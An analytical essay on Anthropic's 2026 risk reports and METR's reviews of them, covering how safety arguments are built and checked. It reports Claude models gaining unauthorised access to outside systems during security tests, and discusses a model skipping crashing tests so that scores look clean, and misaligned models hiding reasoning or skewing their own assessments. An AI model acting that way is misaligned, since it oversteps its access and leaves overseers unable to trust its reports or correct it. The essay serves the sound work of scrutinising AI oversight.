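A developer's risk report sets out how its models could contribute to a catastrophe, how likely that is and what the company is doing about it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is 186 pages long and covers the models the company had on 15 July. It deals with models that do serious damage on their own, automate AI research, or help people make biological or chemical weapons.

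One part of Anthropic's risk report concerns misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts in ways its developer would object to. Anthropic uses eight claims to argue that the risk of catastrophe is low. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without leaving signs of it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, by Anthropic's own account, many of the other claims would fail if this one were false.

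The first claim therefore resembles the leak detectors' power supply. Suppose that three safeguards must all fail before a model can do serious damage, and that each has a 1 in 10 chance of failing. If they are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000. Now suppose there is a 2% chance that the first claim is false, and that none of the safeguards would work in that case:

0.02 + (0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.021

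That is about 1 in 48. These numbers are invented, but going by them, an executive with an hour to read such a report should probably spend most of it on the first claim.

### Who decides

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and described how it chose the model's safety standard in the system card, a document in which a developer reports its tests of a model. Specialist teams wrote a report on what the model could do, and another internal team criticised the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, then decided which standard the model needed. All of these people worked for the company that wanted to sell the model, whereas a nuclear reactor's owner has to convince a regulator.

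A separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 came out after the launch, so outsiders could use it to judge the release but not to influence it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a version from 11 February and then a revised one from 3 March. Customers had been using the model for a month by the time METR's review appeared.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of a risk report. It had not done so for the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR later reviewed two sections of the report anyway.

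### Writing to prove that a model is safe

A safety case must conclude that a system is acceptably safe, while a risk report can also conclude that the risk is high or unknown. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) found growing interest in writing safety cases for the most capable AI models, but little clarity about what they would look like.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a blog post arguing for risk reports. Researchers who have to write a safety case start looking for reasons why the model is safe, which can distort their judgement. The pressure to find such reasons is worse if the company would release the model anyway, because a weak case is then more useful to it than admitting that it couldn't make one. A risk report should gather the strongest evidence on both sides, including incidents, staff views and questions that the evidence can't settle, but it need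 not give a level of risk.

The main objection is that this asks too little of developers. A company that has to prove safety must stop if it can't, but one that only has to report evidence can avoid looking for any, then truthfully write that it has found no compelling evidence of danger. The argument's supporters agree that developers should bear the burden of proof, but they expect that requiring safety cases would produce bad ones. The Nimrod inquiry gives them some support, since the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case already believed it was safe.

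A reader of the Redwood blog replied that renaming the document would make little difference, because researchers who are reluctant to write about extreme dangers would still be reluctant. Anthropic's reports partly support this, since in them the company argues step by step that risk is low, much as it would in a safety case.

But the reports also contain facts that a company keen to look safe would have left out. Anthropic has filters that stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. The August report disclosed that these filters had not run on about 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. The company's first *Risk Report* (2026) came out in February, while this gap was still open, and did not assess the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk as it stood in February from "very low" to "low". The February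 report contained no false statement about the contractors for a reviewer to correct.

### AI that runs the tests

Anthropic staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. In the system card, Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could have influenced the tests of its own abilities. It judged that this was not a significant risk with Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals. That reason is somewhat circular, since the model had worked on the software behind some of the evidence. Anthropic's other reason was that its training methods were unlikely to produce such goals. This reason is not circular, but it is a general expectation about models rather than a finding about Opus 4.6.

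The system card also warns that hurried teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand", which may be a more likely problem than sabotage. Suppose a test keeps crashing, and the model fixes it by skipping the runs that crash. An engineer sees that the error message has gone and approves the change. If the crashes happen mostly on hard tasks, the model's score now mostly reflects the easier ones, and an executive can't tell this from the score. This can happen without any bad intent on the model's part. The programming experiments found the same loss of understanding, but here it affects a safety decision.

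### AI that searches and summarises

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were supposed to be in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company had used AI agents to search for the relevant records so that it could find such cases quickly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts, which included a fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR for an outside review.

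Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software scanned them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the software flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding the four incidents again is only mildly reassuring. A search with a 70% chance of detecting each incident would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The people who designed the search also knew what the four looked like, so it may be better at finding them than at finding other incidents.

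In a similar review of the contractors' 133 million exchanges, Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from people deliberately testing the safeguards, and 62 came from neither group. Staff read all 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Reading the flagged transcripts shows how many were false alarms, but not how many harmful conversations the model failed to flag, and The Next Web mentions no check for those. A random sample would not have helped much. If staff had read 3,000 unflagged exchanges and found nothing harmful, the true rate of missed harmful exchanges could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, which is 133,000 out of 133 million. Planting a few hundred harmful conversations and counting how many the model flags would be more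 informative. Anthropic concluded that the discovery made other unknown problems of this kind more likely.

### AI that drafts the argument

None of these disclosures describes a model drafting the argument of a risk report. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first attempt at such a report, lists four human authors and two internal reviewers. The Next Web's account of the August 2026 report mentions Claude only as a reviewer.

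A list of human authors doesn't show how much of the text they wrote, though. While using a model to debug a test can change a number, using one to draft the argument can determine which numbers appear, which claims depend on which others and what is left out. A developer could state in one sentence of each report how much of the text a model drafted.

### When the assessor may have the fault

In a developer's report, the model that helps with the assessment may have the fault that the assessment is meant to find, and that fault may make the assessment less likely to find it. An AI system that analyses a chemical plant may overlook the shared power supply, but the power supply does not affect the system's analysis.

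Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and that an independent assessment would find the fault 80% of the time. If the assessment finds nothing, the remaining chance is

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 1%

Now suppose the model helps with its own assessment, and that a model with the fault would skew the work enough to cut the detection rate to 20%. A clean result now leaves

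(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95) ≈ 4%

The two reports might be identical, with the same tests and the same clean results, but the second should barely lower the decision maker's estimate of the risk. Someone who doesn't know how much of the work the model did can't tell which case applies. Using a related model as the reviewer may not solve this, because it could have the same fault.

Many faults don't stop a model from helping to detect them. A model that gives poor medical advice may still be good at debugging the test that reveals it. Some evidence also comes from outside the company's tests, such as the records of systems that a model broke into. The worry is greatest for misalignment, which could affect how the model does any task, and it will grow as models do more of the work. The Next Web reports that Claude already writes a large majority of the code in Anthropic's production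 software.

### Right conclusions from weak arguments

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports several times, and its verdicts on the conclusions and on the arguments have often differed.

| METR's review | Risk, and Anthropic's rating | METR on the conclusion | METR on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1: very low | Agreed | Mostly adequate, but overconfident in places |
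| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6: very low | Agreed, because of later evidence | Inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in the models of July 2026: low | Agreed, as a best guess | Far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
| November 2026 | Automated research by the models of July 2026: low | Agreed | Thought a warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

The earliest of these, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), mainly disputed a claim that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the claim was too vague about which tasks it covered and did not apply to simple reasoning, which a model might do without writing anything down. METR still considered the risk low, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

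One of METR's smaller criticisms shows how an expert reader can catch a weak argument that a reviewer who only checked the citations would have passed. Anthropic had noted that users could easily trick the model into breaking its rules, and took this as a sign that it was unreliable at complex tasks. METR agreed that the model was easy to trick but thought this was very weak evidence of unreliability, because a model can be easy to trick and still be capable. METR also wanted Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, so that readers would know what finding would change the conclusion. This request is very close to the second and fourth tests of understanding from the leak detectors.

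Anthropic responded to much of this before publication. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones.

The May 2026 review was harsher. Opus 4.6 had done so well on Anthropic's tests that the scores no longer clearly ruled out the next level of risk from automated research, so the company relied mainly on its staff's impressions and a survey. The system card reports that none of the 16 participants thought the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher with current or near-future tools, although some thought it could with sufficiently powerful tools.

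The February report also cited a staff survey, which METR considered very weak evidence in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the survey framed them. It added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

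The miscount probably made little difference. Even if all 16 people in a random sample answer "no", up to about 17% of the whole staff might answer "yes". The larger problem is that the survey measured opinions about the model instead of what it could do, so all the respondents could agree and be wrong.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. An executive who accepted the February report was therefore right, but for reasons that didn't hold up. This could have happened even if everyone involved was careful and honest and no AI wrote any of the report.

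This matters more because the answer can change. In May, METR had criticized the argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before fully automating it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who remembered only that the risk was "very low" would not have known what to watch for.

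Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reached a similar verdict on misalignment in their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do more harm. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, each improvement removes some of that protection, whereas a more capable model may still be safe if safeguards are what keep the risk low.

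### How much outside reviewers can show

METR's reviewers have seen evidence the public has not, including internal documents and staff interviews. In 2025 Anthropic redacted only small parts of its report, and METR thought the redactions were reasonable. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October 2026 review, but it made no redactions.

Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) have to take much more on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

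On the checking view, this is still quite valuable, because the chain of trust ends with people who examined the evidence. That wasn't so when a commander relied on the report about the Chinese ship. But an official who reads the assessment can't weigh the interpretations, and can therefore do little more than repeat METR's conclusion.

METR has also written a risk report itself, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their own companies. An outside author has less reason than a developer to argue that a model is safe, but still depends on the companies for access.

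### A second model as critic

Another proposal is to have a second AI model criticise the first one's analysis, so that a human judge only has to assess the criticisms instead of finding every fault unaided. Biswas and colleagues found that people judge an AI's answer better when they see arguments for and against it, which gives this proposal some support. But their experiment used questions with known answers, so it is weak evidence that a critic would help someone judge a 186-page report on a risk that nobody can measure.

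For its August report, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew. The model finished in 24 minutes. Its access let it look for omissions that a critic with only the draft would have struggled to find.

The model described the section as candid and largely faithful but made three criticisms. One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain material out of the training data had failed repeatedly, and some tests had leaked into it. Anthropic had also completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about the model's alignment, although it could have published a less detailed version.

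Some of these criticisms would be more useful than others to someone judging the report. An executive can settle the one about the mechanism's failures in an afternoon by asking for the log of them. To decide whether a passage is too reassuring, the executive needs to know the full record, which the report was supposed to provide. The public can't judge the redaction at all.

Mythos 5 was also one of the models under assessment, a conflict of interest it acknowledged at the start of its review. Its praise is therefore weak evidence, since a misaligned model would have a strong reason to call the section candid. Its criticism is more useful because a specific failure is easy to verify whatever the model's motives. Anyone judging a risk report should treat such a review as a list of things to investigate, and should not be reassured if the list is short.

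Anthropic called the criticisms fair and wrote that the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time, but it published the report without doing so. The review took only 24 minutes, so the company could have run it weeks earlier, on a draft it still had time to change.
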